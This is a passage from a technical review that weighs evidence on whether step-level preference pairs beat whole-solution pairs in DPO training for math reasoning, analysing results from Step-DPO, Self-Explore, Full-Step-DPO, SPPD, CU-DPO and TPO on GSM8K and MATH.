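When Chen and colleagues removed the third term, accuracy fell to 80.2% on GSM8K and 58.3% on MATH. The leads over outcome-level DPO shrank to 1.3 and 1.2 points, so about half of the original advantage came from the regularisation rather than the pairs. The term could also help outcome-level pairs, because a value head can score complete solutions, and Chen and colleagues already train theirs to give right ones +1 and wrong ones −1. They did not report an outcome-level run with the term.

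The third term's weight is so small that it hardly affects a pair the model is still learning. If v is 1, the term's pull balances that of the DPO loss only when r reaches about 4.9, and by then the model already ranks the pair correctly with more than 99% confidence. The term probably keeps r from growing much further on pairs the model has already learned. Chen and colleagues found that their models ranked training pairs much better than pairs from new problems, a kind of overfitting that such a limit would reduce. Outcome-level training may need the same limit just as much.

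The remaining lead of a little over a point still cannot be credited to the step-level pairs alone. The preference stage also minimises an ordinary fine-tuning loss on correct solutions, weighted five times as heavily as the DPO term, and a loss that teaches the value head to predict step values. The value head shares almost all its parameters with the language model, so training it also changes the language model. Chen and colleagues do not state how they built the outcome-level pairs, how many they used, or whether the baseline's loss included the fine-tuning term. As noted earlier, only half of the step-level pairs in a full set share an exact opening.

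The GSM8K score adds to the doubt. Chen and colleagues note that GSM8K problems usually take a single step in their format, where one step can contain a whole Python program. When a solution has only one step, a step-level pair is almost an outcome-level pair, because there are no correct earlier steps to protect and the rejected step contains the entire calculation. Yet the lead on GSM8K was slightly larger than on MATH, with or without regularisation. Better localisation of errors cannot easily explain that, though some of what the model learned from MATH pairs may have carried over. The extra losses would be a simpler explanation.

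### Finding the first error by sampling

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the largest lead in *Self-Explore*, where they located errors without having a human or GPT-4 read the solutions. They first fine-tuned a model on human solutions, had it write 100 solutions per training problem, and fine-tuned a second version on the ones with correct answers. The preference stage started from this second version. To make outcome-level pairs, they matched each correct solution with the incorrect one farthest from it in edit distance, using each solution once.

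They then converted these into step-level pairs. For each wrong solution, the starting model writes four completions from the end of each step. The first step from which all four completions fail counts as the first error, which Hwang and colleagues call the "first pit". If every step leads to at least one success, they discard the pair. The rejected output is the first error alone. The chosen output is a complete, successful continuation from the point just before the error. If the error is in the solution's first step, they keep the original chosen solution.

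DeepSeekMath-Base-7B scored 78.47% on GSM8K when trained on step-level pairs and 74.83% when trained on outcome-level pairs, a difference of 3.64 points. On MATH it scored 37.68% and 34.92%, a difference of 2.76 points. Hwang and colleagues state these differences in their introduction without naming the model, so the figures are easy to mistake for averages. The averages in their abstract, 11.57 points on GSM8K and 2.89 on MATH, cover three models and measure the gain over supervised fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues also report that step-level pairs beat outcome-level pairs on the other two models, Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B.

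The two training sets were nearly the same size. For DeepSeekMath, the conversion kept 38,618 of 38,872 pairs on GSM8K and 39,496 of 39,769 on MATH. Hwang and colleagues also searched over three learning rates for DPO training and reported the best performance over three epochs (passes through the data). Picking the best result inflates the scores somewhat, particularly if they used the test set to pick it. But tuning for both kinds of pair is fairer than tuning only the new method.

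The outcome-level baseline nonetheless barely improved on MATH, rising from 34.82% to 34.92%, a gain of five problems. Hwang and colleagues suggest that outcome labels give a much weaker training signal. The baseline was also weak when they sampled 100 answers to each MATH test problem instead of one. The step-level model's answers were correct 36.7% of the time, against 33.7% for the outcome-level model and 33.6% for a model fine-tuned only on its own correct solutions.

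#### How much the location matters

If the model succeeds from a given step 20% of the time, four attempts will all fail 41% of the time, even if the step is valid. The procedure must therefore label many difficult but correct steps as errors, especially on MATH. Hwang and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B by raising the number of completions from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. As the number rose, the apparent first error moved later in the solution. On MATH, its average position went from step 1.86 to step 3.13.

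Accuracy did not improve with more completions. The MATH scores were 17.48%, 17.40%, 17.44% and 17.10%, and GSM8K fell from 70.96% with 4 completions to 70.05% with 32. This is some evidence against the view that step-level pairs work because they pinpoint the mistake, since the labelled first error moved by more than a step on average and accuracy barely changed. Hwang and colleagues argue that a correct step may still be worth avoiding if the model usually goes wrong after it. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it supports labelling steps by value, not the claim that the labels locate errors. The average first-error position of 1.86 also suggests that a large share of first errors were in the first step, and those pairs share no opening steps.

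#### What the rest of the pair contributes

Hwang and colleagues also varied how much of each output went into the pair. All four runs below use DeepSeekMath.

| Chosen output | Rejected output | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole right solution | A whole wrong solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| The next correct step only | The first error only | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| A correct continuation to the end | The first error and all later steps | 75.89 | 36.82 |
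| A correct continuation to the end | The first error only | 78.47 | 37.68 |

The pairs in the second row have the same form as those of Lai and colleagues, with one step compared against another. These pairs beat outcome-level pairs on MATH by 0.84 points, almost exactly the 0.8 that Lai and colleagues found on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The pairs in the third row resemble those of Lu and colleagues, in which both outputs continue past the point where they diverge. These pairs beat outcome-level pairs by 1.90 points on MATH and 1.06 on GSM8K.

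The best result comes from pairing a long chosen output with a short rejected one. On GSM8K, cutting the steps after the error from the rejected output adds 2.58 points, more than twice the third row's lead over whole solutions. Hwang and colleagues argue that these steps may be sound reasoning from a wrong number, so penalising them harms the model's coherence. The difference in length may also explain the gain. When the chosen output is several times longer than the rejected one, far more of the loss goes towards raising the probability of correct text, and training becomes more like extra fine-tuning on good solutions. The two outputs are also less alike, which may reduce the risk that the chosen one loses probability. These runs don't distinguish between the explanations.

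On Mistral-7B, the step-level pairs also beat outcome-level pairs under IPO and KTO, two other preference-training objectives, so the advantage is not specific to the DPO loss.

### Who wrote the chosen text

Some of the difference between step-level and outcome-level pairs may come from the source of the correct text. Lai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write the corrected steps instead of taking them from the model's own successful completions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.8% on MATH with its own steps, 55.1% with GPT-4's steps, and 55.0% with outcome-level pairs. Using GPT-4's steps therefore removed nearly all of the step-level advantage. Lai and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-4's wording, to which the model assigns low probability and which it has trouble learning to prefer.

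Hwang and colleagues ran a broader version of the test with Mistral-7B on a small set of 5,800 pairs, one per problem. Training on outcome-level pairs gave a score of 66.64% on GSM8K. The scores from step-level pairs depended on which model located the error and wrote the chosen continuation.

| Model that located the error and wrote the continuation | GSM8K | Lead over outcome-level pairs |
|---|---|---|
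| DeepSeekMath | 66.79 | 0.15 |
| Mistral, first fine-tuned version | 67.70 | 1.06 |
| Mistral, second fine-tuned version (the starting model) | 68.46 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4 | 69.14 | 2.50 |

The first fine-tuned version of Mistral also wrote the solutions in the outcome-level pairs, so the second row is the better match for the baseline, which it beats by 14 problems. The usual method uses the second version and gains a further 0.76 points, possibly because that version's text is closer to what the starting model would write. The main DeepSeekMath comparison has the same mismatch, because its chosen continuations came from a later version of the model than the baseline's chosen solutions did.

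GPT-4's continuations did best in the test by Hwang and colleagues but worse than the model's own in the test by Lai and colleagues. These findings need not conflict, because Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to keep the style of the preceding steps, and its continuations beat Mistral's own by nine problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) avoids the mismatch between the model and its training data by collecting new data as the model changes. In each round, the current model builds a search tree of partial solutions for a batch of problems and evaluates them itself. DPO then trains the model on step-level pairs from the trees, and the updated model builds the next round's trees. A matched outcome-level control would need new whole solutions from the updated model in every round. If it used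 a fixed set from the original model, the comparison could not separate the effect of step-level pairs from the effect of newer data.

### The leads against sampling error

The four groups' results tables do not show how often two models disagree, but the significance calculation can run backwards. A lead of g on n problems is statistically significant if the models disagree on no more than a fraction

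$$d_{\max} = n\left(\frac{g}{1.96}\right)^2$$

of the problems, with g written as a fraction. For a lead of 1.6 points on MATH, this gives 5,000 × (0.016/1.96)², or 33%. Two models from the same starting point should disagree less often than unrelated ones, which would disagree on 50% of the problems at 50% accuracy and on 32% at 80%. A high d_max is therefore reassuring, while one below about 10% leaves the lead within reach of chance.

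The table gives the main comparisons in percentages, with the equal-data control as the outcome-level score for Lu and colleagues.

| Test set | Source | Starting model | Start | Outcome-level | Step-level | Lead | d_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 0.8 | 8% |
| MATH | Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 1.6 | 33% |
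| MATH | Chen and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-7B | 56.9 | 57.1 | 59.5 | 2.4 | 75% |
| MATH | Chen and colleagues, no regularisation | DeepSeekMath-7B | 56.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 1.2 | 19% |
| MATH | Lu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, own fine-tuning | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 2.0 | 52% |
| MATH | Lu and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 0.3 | 1% |
| MATH | Lu and colleagues | MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 2.2 | 63% |
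| MATH | Lu and colleagues | InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 0.6 | 5% |
| MATH | Hwang and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-7B | 34.8 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 2.8 | 99% |
| GSM8K | Chen and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-7B | 77.7 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 2.8 | 27% |
| GSM8K | Chen and colleagues, no regularisation | DeepSeekMath-7B | 77.7 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 1.3 | 6% |
| GSM8K | Lu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, own fine-tuning | 76.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 1.1 | 4% |
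| GSM8K | Lu and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 0.3 | under 1% |
| GSM8K | Lu and colleagues | MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 2.1 | 15% |
| GSM8K | Lu and colleagues | InternLM2-20B | 86.4 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 0.3 | under 1% |
| GSM8K | Hwang and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-7B | 71.4 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 3.6 | 45% |

Five of the leads would be significant even if the two models disagreed as often as unrelated models with the same scores. Four are on MATH, from the full method of Chen and colleagues, two of the models of Lu and colleagues, and DeepSeekMath in the experiment of Hwang and colleagues. DeepSeekMath also has the fifth, on GSM8K. The MathCoder lead depends on a control that got worse with more data, and another comes from a method that includes the regularisation term. That leaves two experiments with a clear lead that the pairs could plausibly explain.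 The 72-billion-parameter result of Lai and colleagues is probably real too, because it would lose significance only if the two models disagreed on a third of MATH, which is unlikely for models with the same starting point. Their 7-billion-parameter result, the MetaMath result and the 20-billion-parameter result could all be chance.

The step-level model is ahead in all eight pairs of trained models in the table, counting the method of Chen and colleagues once. This consistency is some evidence for step-level pairs, since it would occur once in 256 times if the two kinds of pair were equally good. But groups rarely publish a comparison in which their own new method loses to the baseline, so the pattern is partly a product of selection. The median lead, without the regularisation, is 1.4 points on MATH across the eight comparisons and 1.2 on GSM8K across the six that have scores there. None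 of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs.

### The design that isolates the pairs best

The third row of the ablation by Hwang and colleagues comes closest to changing only the pairs. It keeps the model, loss and wrong solutions the same, and the number of pairs almost the same. Both outputs also continue past the error, as in outcome-level pairs. The main change is that the chosen and rejected outputs share an opening, though the chosen text also comes from a slightly later version of the model. The pairs with a shared opening led by 1.90 points on MATH and 1.06 on GSM8K.

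Lu and colleagues produced wrong endings in a different way and found almost the same leads, 2.0 and 1.1 points, on their own fine-tuned Mistral model. The agreement is encouraging, but the lead on MATH isn't always about 2 points. With their MetaMath model, it was 0.3 on both tests. The equal-data control is the next best design because the number of pairs can't explain the difference, although the step-level set still contains outcome-level pairs. The comparison by Lai and colleagues is harder to interpret because only one of the two datasets involved careful reading by a person or GPT-4. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is the weakest at isolating the effect of the pairs, because the loss changed as well.

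Even the best of these designs depends on how well the outcome-level training was done. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the equal-data control raised MATH scores by 0.8 to 2.5 points over the starting model. In the other three groups' 7-billion-parameter experiments, outcome-level training raised them by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Outcome-level pairs may teach a model little about competition mathematics, or the baselines may not have been tuned well enough to tell.

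## Re-runs by other groups, and the quality of the outcome-level baseline

Research groups that propose a new method usually rerun older ones for comparison. They have no incentive to make the older methods look good, so a gain that reappears in their rerun deserves more trust than the inventors' own figure. For the same reason, a poor score for an older method is less convincing. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu and colleagues tested step-level and outcome-level pairs on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found both kinds of result.

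### Retesting the step-level models

For two of the four, Xu and colleagues downloaded the models Lai and colleagues released and ran the official test script on them. They trained the other two on step-level pairs themselves, using Lai and colleagues' public code and dataset. These were MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which Lu and colleagues had also used, and Meta's Llama-3-8B, which Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned on worked solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

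| Starting model | Who did the step-level training | MATH, start | MATH, outcome-level | MATH, step-level | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, outcome-level | GSM8K, step-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Lai and colleagues | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | Lai and colleagues | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Xu and colleagues | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 |
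| Llama-3-8B | Xu and colleagues | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 |

On the two released models, step-level training gained 1.2 and 1.0 points on MATH, exactly as in the original paper. The starting models scored about a point below Lai and colleagues' figures on MATH, and the step-level models fell short by the same amounts. Any differences in how the two laboratories tested the models therefore affected both scores equally and did not change the gain. On GSM8K the gains were 0.2 and 0.1 points, and the original paper also found almost no gain there (0.0 and 0.3).

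Retesting the released model on the same problems mainly rules out reporting mistakes and an unusually favourable prompt, because the model will give nearly the same answers each time. Finding out whether the original training run was lucky requires training the model again.

The two newly trained models come closer to a real replication, and their results are mixed. On MATH, MetaMath-Mistral gained 0.7 points and Llama-3 lost 0.8. Either change could be chance, since it is significant only if training changed whether the answer was correct on no more than about 6% of the problems for MetaMath-Mistral, or 8% for Llama-3. On GSM8K they gained 1.9 and 1.6 points, or 25 and 21 problems, which is borderline by the same test. The released models improved on MATH but hardly at all on GSM8K, where they already scored 86% to 88%. The new models started about 10 points lower on GSM8K and improved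 mainly there.

### Whose steps are in the public dataset

Defenders of step-level pairs could plausibly attribute the weak MATH results to the public pairs, which contain steps that another model wrote. As described earlier, Lai and colleagues' Qwen2 model gained less from GPT-4's steps than from its own. MetaMath-Mistral and Llama-3-8B may also have gained less because they trained on steps they didn't write.

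Lai and colleagues' own models probably had the same mismatch, which weakens this reply. Their paper describes a single set of about 10,000 pairs and reports results for eight starting models from three developers. Unless they built a separate set for each model, which the main text does not mention, most of the eight were trained on another model's steps. All eight gained 1.0 to 3.0 points on MATH, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 that gained 2.6.

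The main text does not name the model that wrote the public pairs. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Why Step-Level DPO Is Revolutionizing LLM Math Reasoning*, names DeepSeek-Math-Instruct, but the post is a condensed repost of a blog article and may have confused two datasets. Lai and colleagues used DeepSeekMath to write the worked solutions for the fine-tuning stage, starting from the same collections of problems. If DeepSeekMath also wrote the pairs, its style would be familiar to every model fine-tuned on those solutions, including most of the models in the original paper, but less familiar to MetaMath-Mistral, which had a different fine-tuning set. That would partly support the reply for MetaMath-Mistral, but Llama-3 was the model that lost accuracy on MATH. Sampling new pairs from each of the two models and retraining would settle the matter, but Xu and colleagues did not report doing this.

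### Outcome-level training that damaged the model

The outcome-level scores in the table are much stranger. Outcome-level training left DeepSeekMath unchanged on MATH and raised its GSM8K score by 0.9 points, which put it ahead of the step-level model on that test. But outcome-level training lowered all six scores of the other three models. Qwen2 fell from 53.9% to 20.0% on MATH and from 88.3% to 27.3% on GSM8K. The published table misprints the 33.9-point drop on MATH as 23.9. Qwen2 also fell from 92.7% to 25.6% on AddSub, a set of 395 addition and subtraction problems.

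A model that can no longer solve most addition problems is broadly damaged. One possible cause is the DPO weakness described earlier, in which training makes the chosen solutions less likely along with the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues treat the collapse as an example of DPO's known instability, but they do not report the model's outputs or how the probability of the chosen solutions changed.

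Other groups trained the same starting models on outcome-level pairs without trouble. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2-7B's MATH score rose slightly. Lu and colleagues' outcome-level run on MetaMath-Mistral reached 29.0% on MATH and 81.4% on GSM8K, which is 4.2 and 10.7 points above Xu and colleagues' 24.8% and 70.7%. Both groups list the same starting scores, although these match MetaMath's published figures and either group may have copied them. Lu and colleagues' lead for step-level pairs on that model was only 0.3 points, so the laboratory mattered far more than the type of pair. Their outcome-level model even beat the one that Xu and colleagues trained on step-level pairs, by 0.1 points on MATH and 1.8 on GSM8K.

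#### What could have gone wrong

Xu and colleagues do not separately describe the data and settings of the outcome-level baseline. The simplest guess is that they reused the ones from their own method. The baseline would then have trained on up to 16 pairs for each of roughly 10,000 problems, or at most about 160,000 pairs and 2,500 updates, with β = 0.05. Lai and colleagues used β = 0.4 for their 7-billion-parameter models.

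An eightfold difference in β matters because DPO multiplies the margin M by β before applying σ. For σ(βM) to reach 90%, βM has to reach log 9, about 2.2. At β = 0.4, M has to reach 5.5, so the probability of the chosen solution relative to the rejected one has to grow about 240-fold. At β = 0.05, M has to reach 44, and the ratio has to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹. Until then, the pair keeps a substantial weight in the gradient, and training keeps pushing the two solutions apart. A low β therefore lets the model drift much further from its starting point.

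But a low β cannot be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' own method used 0.05 and improved every model on both tests. That method is also more like the baseline than the test scores suggest. It takes pairs of whole solutions and weights each step's gradient according to the step's score r, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight is proportional to e^(0.5r) in a chosen solution and to e^(−0.5r) in a rejected one, so a step can get at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the weight of another step in the same solution. In one of their examples, a model adds the cost of CDs that the buyer decided not to buy. That step scored 0.36, and the correct step before it scored 0.93. If the solution were the rejected one in a pair, the faulty step would get only 1.33 times the weight of the correct one.

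With weights this close to equal, the method is nearly DPO on whole solutions, and Xu and colleagues describe DPO as the limit in which the weights become equal. Yet Qwen2 reached 55.4% on MATH with their method and 20.0% with DPO. The formulas also show that their weights add up to 1 within a solution, whereas DPO counts every step in full, so DPO's gradients are several times larger. That is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, since the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients and cancels most of a uniform change in their size. The two runs probably differed in their data or settings as well, or training was so close to breaking down that a small change made it fail.

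#### Replacing the broken baseline with a floor

Researchers can keep a model close to its starting point by stopping preference training early, raising β or lowering the learning rate, and in the limit the model doesn't change at all. A tuned outcome-level baseline should therefore score no worse than the starting model, apart from noise, and a score far below that indicates a failed training run.

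In this experiment's raw scores, step-level pairs beat outcome-level pairs by an average of about 12 points on MATH and 22 on GSM8K. If every outcome-level score below the starting model's score is raised to that score, the average leads shrink to 0.5 and 0.7 points. These corrected leads probably still overstate the advantage of step-level pairs, because a well-tuned outcome-level run might have improved on its starting model. They are also smaller than the median leads the methods' inventors reported, which were 1.4 and 1.2 points.

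The collapse may still reflect a practical advantage for step-level pairs. Training on them did not collapse on any of the four models, and a method that works with ordinary settings is more useful than one that needs careful tuning. But the step-level runs used code and settings that Lai and colleagues had already worked out for such pairs. To compare robustness, researchers would have to train on both kinds of pair over the same range of β, learning rates and training lengths, and report how often each kind led to collapse.

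### Protecting the chosen solution

One safeguard is to add a likelihood term to the DPO loss. Pang and colleagues did this for whole solutions in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). In its simplest form the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where λ is a positive constant. The added term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen solution. The DPO loss alone can fall while the chosen solution becomes less likely, because it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. With λ = 1, the added term lowers the loss by 0.69 when the chosen solution's probability doubles and raises it by 0.69 when that probability halves, so training now favours making the chosen solution more likely.

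Chen and colleagues' step-level method already includes a fine-tuning term of this kind, but the outcome-level baseline that Xu and colleagues list is plain DPO. Comparing a step-level method that has this safeguard with an outcome-level method that lacks it would partly measure the effect of the safeguard.

### A stronger outcome-level recipe

*SPPD* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much outcome-level pairs can achieve with better preparation. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B in stages. They had the model write about 55 solutions to each of 10,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and an existing process reward model from the company Skywork scored every step. For each problem, they picked the correct solution whose worst step scored highest and the incorrect solution whose worst step scored lowest. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen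 correct solutions, then applied DPO to the pairs of whole solutions.

They turned to step-level pairs only after that. They sampled solutions as a tree with two branches at each point, so many solutions shared an opening. They then kept pairs of next steps whose scores differed by more than 0.5. In one published pair, the problem is to evaluate 64² − 36². The chosen step correctly gives 64 + 36 = 100 and 64 − 36 = 28. The rejected step gives 100 × 28 as 1,400 instead of 2,800.

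The table shows accuracy after each stage, in percent. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set.

| Stage | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0 | 82.3 |
| After fine-tuning on selected solutions | 64.4 | 88.1 |
| After outcome-level pairs | 68.2 | 89.3 |
| After plain step-level pairs | 69.6 | 89.4 |
| After step-level pairs with a margin (instead of plain ones) | 71.0 | 89.8 |

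Outcome-level pairs added 3.8 points on the MATH subset, more than in any of the earlier comparisons on the full set. Plain step-level pairs added another 1.4 points. The method in the last row also uses a margin that depends on the difference between the two steps' scores, so its result reflects Yi and colleagues' new loss as well as the pairs.

These gains don't show that outcome-level pairs are almost three times as effective, because the step-level stage started from a model that had already been through outcome-level training, which may have used up the easiest improvements. Yi and colleagues did not try the reverse order, or replace the step-level pairs with a second round of outcome-level pairs. A second outcome-level round would be the better control, because more training alone might account for part of the gain. When they repeated the procedure with new solutions sampled from the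 improved model, the score rose by a further 1.2 points. The gains are also small. With 500 problems, 1.4 points is seven problems and 3.8 points is nineteen, and the standard error of one score is about 2.1 points.

Each outcome-level pair compared whole solutions, but the process reward model had selected them based on their steps. A correct answer that relied on a dubious step was less likely to become the preferred solution. Pairs of whole solutions can therefore carry some of the information that step-level pairs provide, even when the two solutions don't share opening steps. Most of the outcome-level baselines described earlier lacked this filtering, so they may understate how well pairs of whole solutions can work.

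Yi and colleagues used β = 0.1 and the same optimiser and learning rate for both kinds of pair, and the outcome-level stage improved the model. Their β was only twice the value that may have been used when Qwen2-7B collapsed. But they used plain stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike AdamW, does not enlarge small gradients, so their updates may have been much smaller.

### Whole solutions that beat step-level pairs

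The step-level method lost in one 2026 comparison. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* introduces CU-DPO, which trains on pairs of whole solutions labelled by more than the final answer. For each of 450 training problems, the starting model writes eight solutions under eight different prompts, which ask it, for example, to work backwards or check the answer. A language model grades each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. A nearly right solution with one arithmetic slip may get about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2.

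Training has two phases. The first uses 3,150 pairs that compare the best of the eight solutions with each of the others, to teach the model which approach suits a problem. The second uses 2,680 pairs in which both solutions take the same approach. Many of these pair an original solution with a version the model has repaired.

The researchers compared the method with Step-DPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 150 test problems from each of three sets. Scores are percentages.

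| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet | Average gain over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 | |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 2.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 | 6.0 |
| Both | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 | 8.2 |

The last column is recalculated from the scores. The paper reports average gains of 2.4, 5.0 and 7.1, which do not match its own rows.

On the three test sets combined, CU-DPO scores 3.8 points higher than Step-DPO. This lead would be statistically significant if only one of the two models was correct on up to about 17% of the 450 problems. Step-DPO gains 2.1 points over the starting model, or two to four problems on each set. That gain would be significant only if Step-DPO and the starting model differed in correctness on less than about 5% of the problems, so it could easily be chance.

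This result does not clearly show that whole-solution pairs work better. The main text does not report how many step-level pairs the Step-DPO baseline used or which model wrote them, so this baseline is open to the same doubt as the outcome-level baselines in other papers. CU-DPO also had a grader's detailed scores and a repair procedure, and the comparison does not include ordinary outcome-level DPO.

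*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* attributes CU-DPO's lead to the choice of approach, which it calls the main bottleneck. On DeepMath, however, the first phase, which teaches that choice, raised the score from 64.2% to 66.1%, while the second phase, which teaches the model to carry out a given approach better, raised it to 69.8%, almost twice as large a gain. The second phase's pairs mostly differ in local corrections, such as a fixed algebra error, so they somewhat resemble step-level pairs even though both outputs in each pair are complete solutions.

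Step-level training added 2.2 points after CU-DPO and 2.1 points without it. In the *SPPD* experiment, it added 1.4 points after training on outcome-level pairs. Lai and colleagues likewise gained 1.5 points on MATH by applying it to DeepSeekMath-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Step-level pairs therefore seem to add about one or two points even after training on whole solutions. None of the three experiments gave the control model an equal amount of further outcome-level training, so extra training could explain some of these gains.

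### An informal replication

The public Step-DPO dataset allows a direct test because it includes pairs of whole solutions as well as pairs of single steps. Baobao Algorithm Notes describes training on both, once with DPO and once with TDPO, a token-level variant. Both kinds of pair come from the same source, which was probably not true in Xu and colleagues' comparison. The repost omits the results tables and gives only one score, 87.11% on GSM8K for a TDPO model. Without a score for outcome-level DPO, it doesn't show which kind of pair worked better.

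The repost also reports that preference training broke down quickly, especially in mathematics and coding, when all the pairs came from the fine-tuned model itself. Training was more stable with pairs from other prompts or models. This contradicts Lai and colleagues' recommendation, and it would fit the collapse of Qwen2-7B if Xu and colleagues trained that model on its own solutions. But it is not a general rule, because Lu and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both used solutions from the model being trained, and their outcome-level models improved.

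## How fine the unit should be: whole solutions, steps or tokens

Most of the comparisons so far changed both the pairs and the data. Several later experiments hold more of the method fixed and vary how much of each solution, or which part of it, a training update acts on.

The gradient of the DPO loss shows what there is to vary. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\Big[\sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\Big]$$

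Here M is the margin defined earlier, y_{w,t} and y_{l,t} are the t-th tokens of the chosen and rejected outputs, and each probability depends on the text before the token. In ordinary DPO on whole solutions, the weight w_t is 1 for every token. A pair that stops after one step gives weight 1 to the tokens of that step and 0 to all others. Token-level training can give each token its own weight. A finer unit therefore lets the weights vary over shorter stretches of text, but someone still has to decide which tokens get large weights. The factor σ(−βM) scales the training update from the whole pair.

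### Weighting every step by its reward

Full-Step-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues described earlier, weights every step of a whole solution by its reward-model score. In a chosen solution, the weight of step i, with score r_i, is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

In a rejected solution γ changes sign, so steps with lower scores get more weight. Xu and colleagues call γ the reward temperature, but it multiplies the score, so a higher value makes the weights less equal. If the three steps of a rejected solution score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, each gets a third of the weight at γ = 0. The third step gets 40% at γ = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, and 91% at γ = 5.

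Equal weights give DPO, and Xu and colleagues liken a very large γ to Step-DPO, but that comparison is loose. With a very large γ, one step in each solution keeps all the weight. In the rejected solution that step is probably the mistake, but in the chosen solution it is the step with the highest score, which may be a trivial opening line. The two steps also need not follow the same text. Poor accuracy at a high γ would therefore be weak evidence against Step-DPO.

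The method beat step-level pairs on all four starting models.

| Starting model | MATH, step-level pairs | MATH, Full-Step-DPO | GSM8K, step-level pairs | GSM8K, Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8 | 35.0 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 52.9 | 53.2 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.9 | 55.4 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

The leads of 0.3 and 0.5 points on MATH for the last two models could easily be due to chance. The methods in the table also differ in their training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. The step-level models trained on about 10,000 public pairs, while Full-Step-DPO used up to 16 pairs per problem, built from solutions that the reward model had ranked.

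Xu and colleagues ran a better test, a sweep of γ on MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate value. This fits the idea that training should emphasise suspicious steps without discarding the others, but one model is weak evidence for a general rule. The best γ depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores. If it scored sound steps 0.99 and faulty ones 0.01, γ could be much smaller than with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 and still produce the same weights. The reward model was also trained on solutions by Qwen2, not by the Mistral model in the sweep. A sweep on a second model with its own reward model would show whether the best γ changes.

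### Step weights tested over twenty runs

In *TPO*, Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) measured the effect of step weights more carefully. They started from 10,795 problems in Lai and colleagues' public dataset, each with one right and one wrong solution. For each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote eight more solutions, branching off from intermediate steps of the right one. ChatGPT scored the solutions from −100 to 100. Their method, Tree Preference Optimization, learns from all ten ranked solutions instead of one pair and gives more weight to comparisons between solutions far apart in score or rank.

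The method also pairs the k-th steps of two solutions and multiplies their contribution to the margin by one plus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Two steps that differ in a single number, such as 48 + 24 = 72 and 48 + 24 = 62, would count almost twice as much as two unrelated steps. Openings that are identical word for word still contribute nothing.

Removing the step weights lowered the MATH score by 0.38 points for both Qwen2-7B-Instruct and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. Removing the ranked lists lowered it by 1.10 and 2.19 points respectively. A difference of 0.38 points is 19 problems, which would normally be too small to trust, but Liao and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with and without the step weights. Qwen2 averaged 55.54% with them and 55.18% without, and DeepSeekMath averaged 51.31% with them and 50.78% without. Both differences are statistically significant,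 so the step weights help, by about half a point or less.

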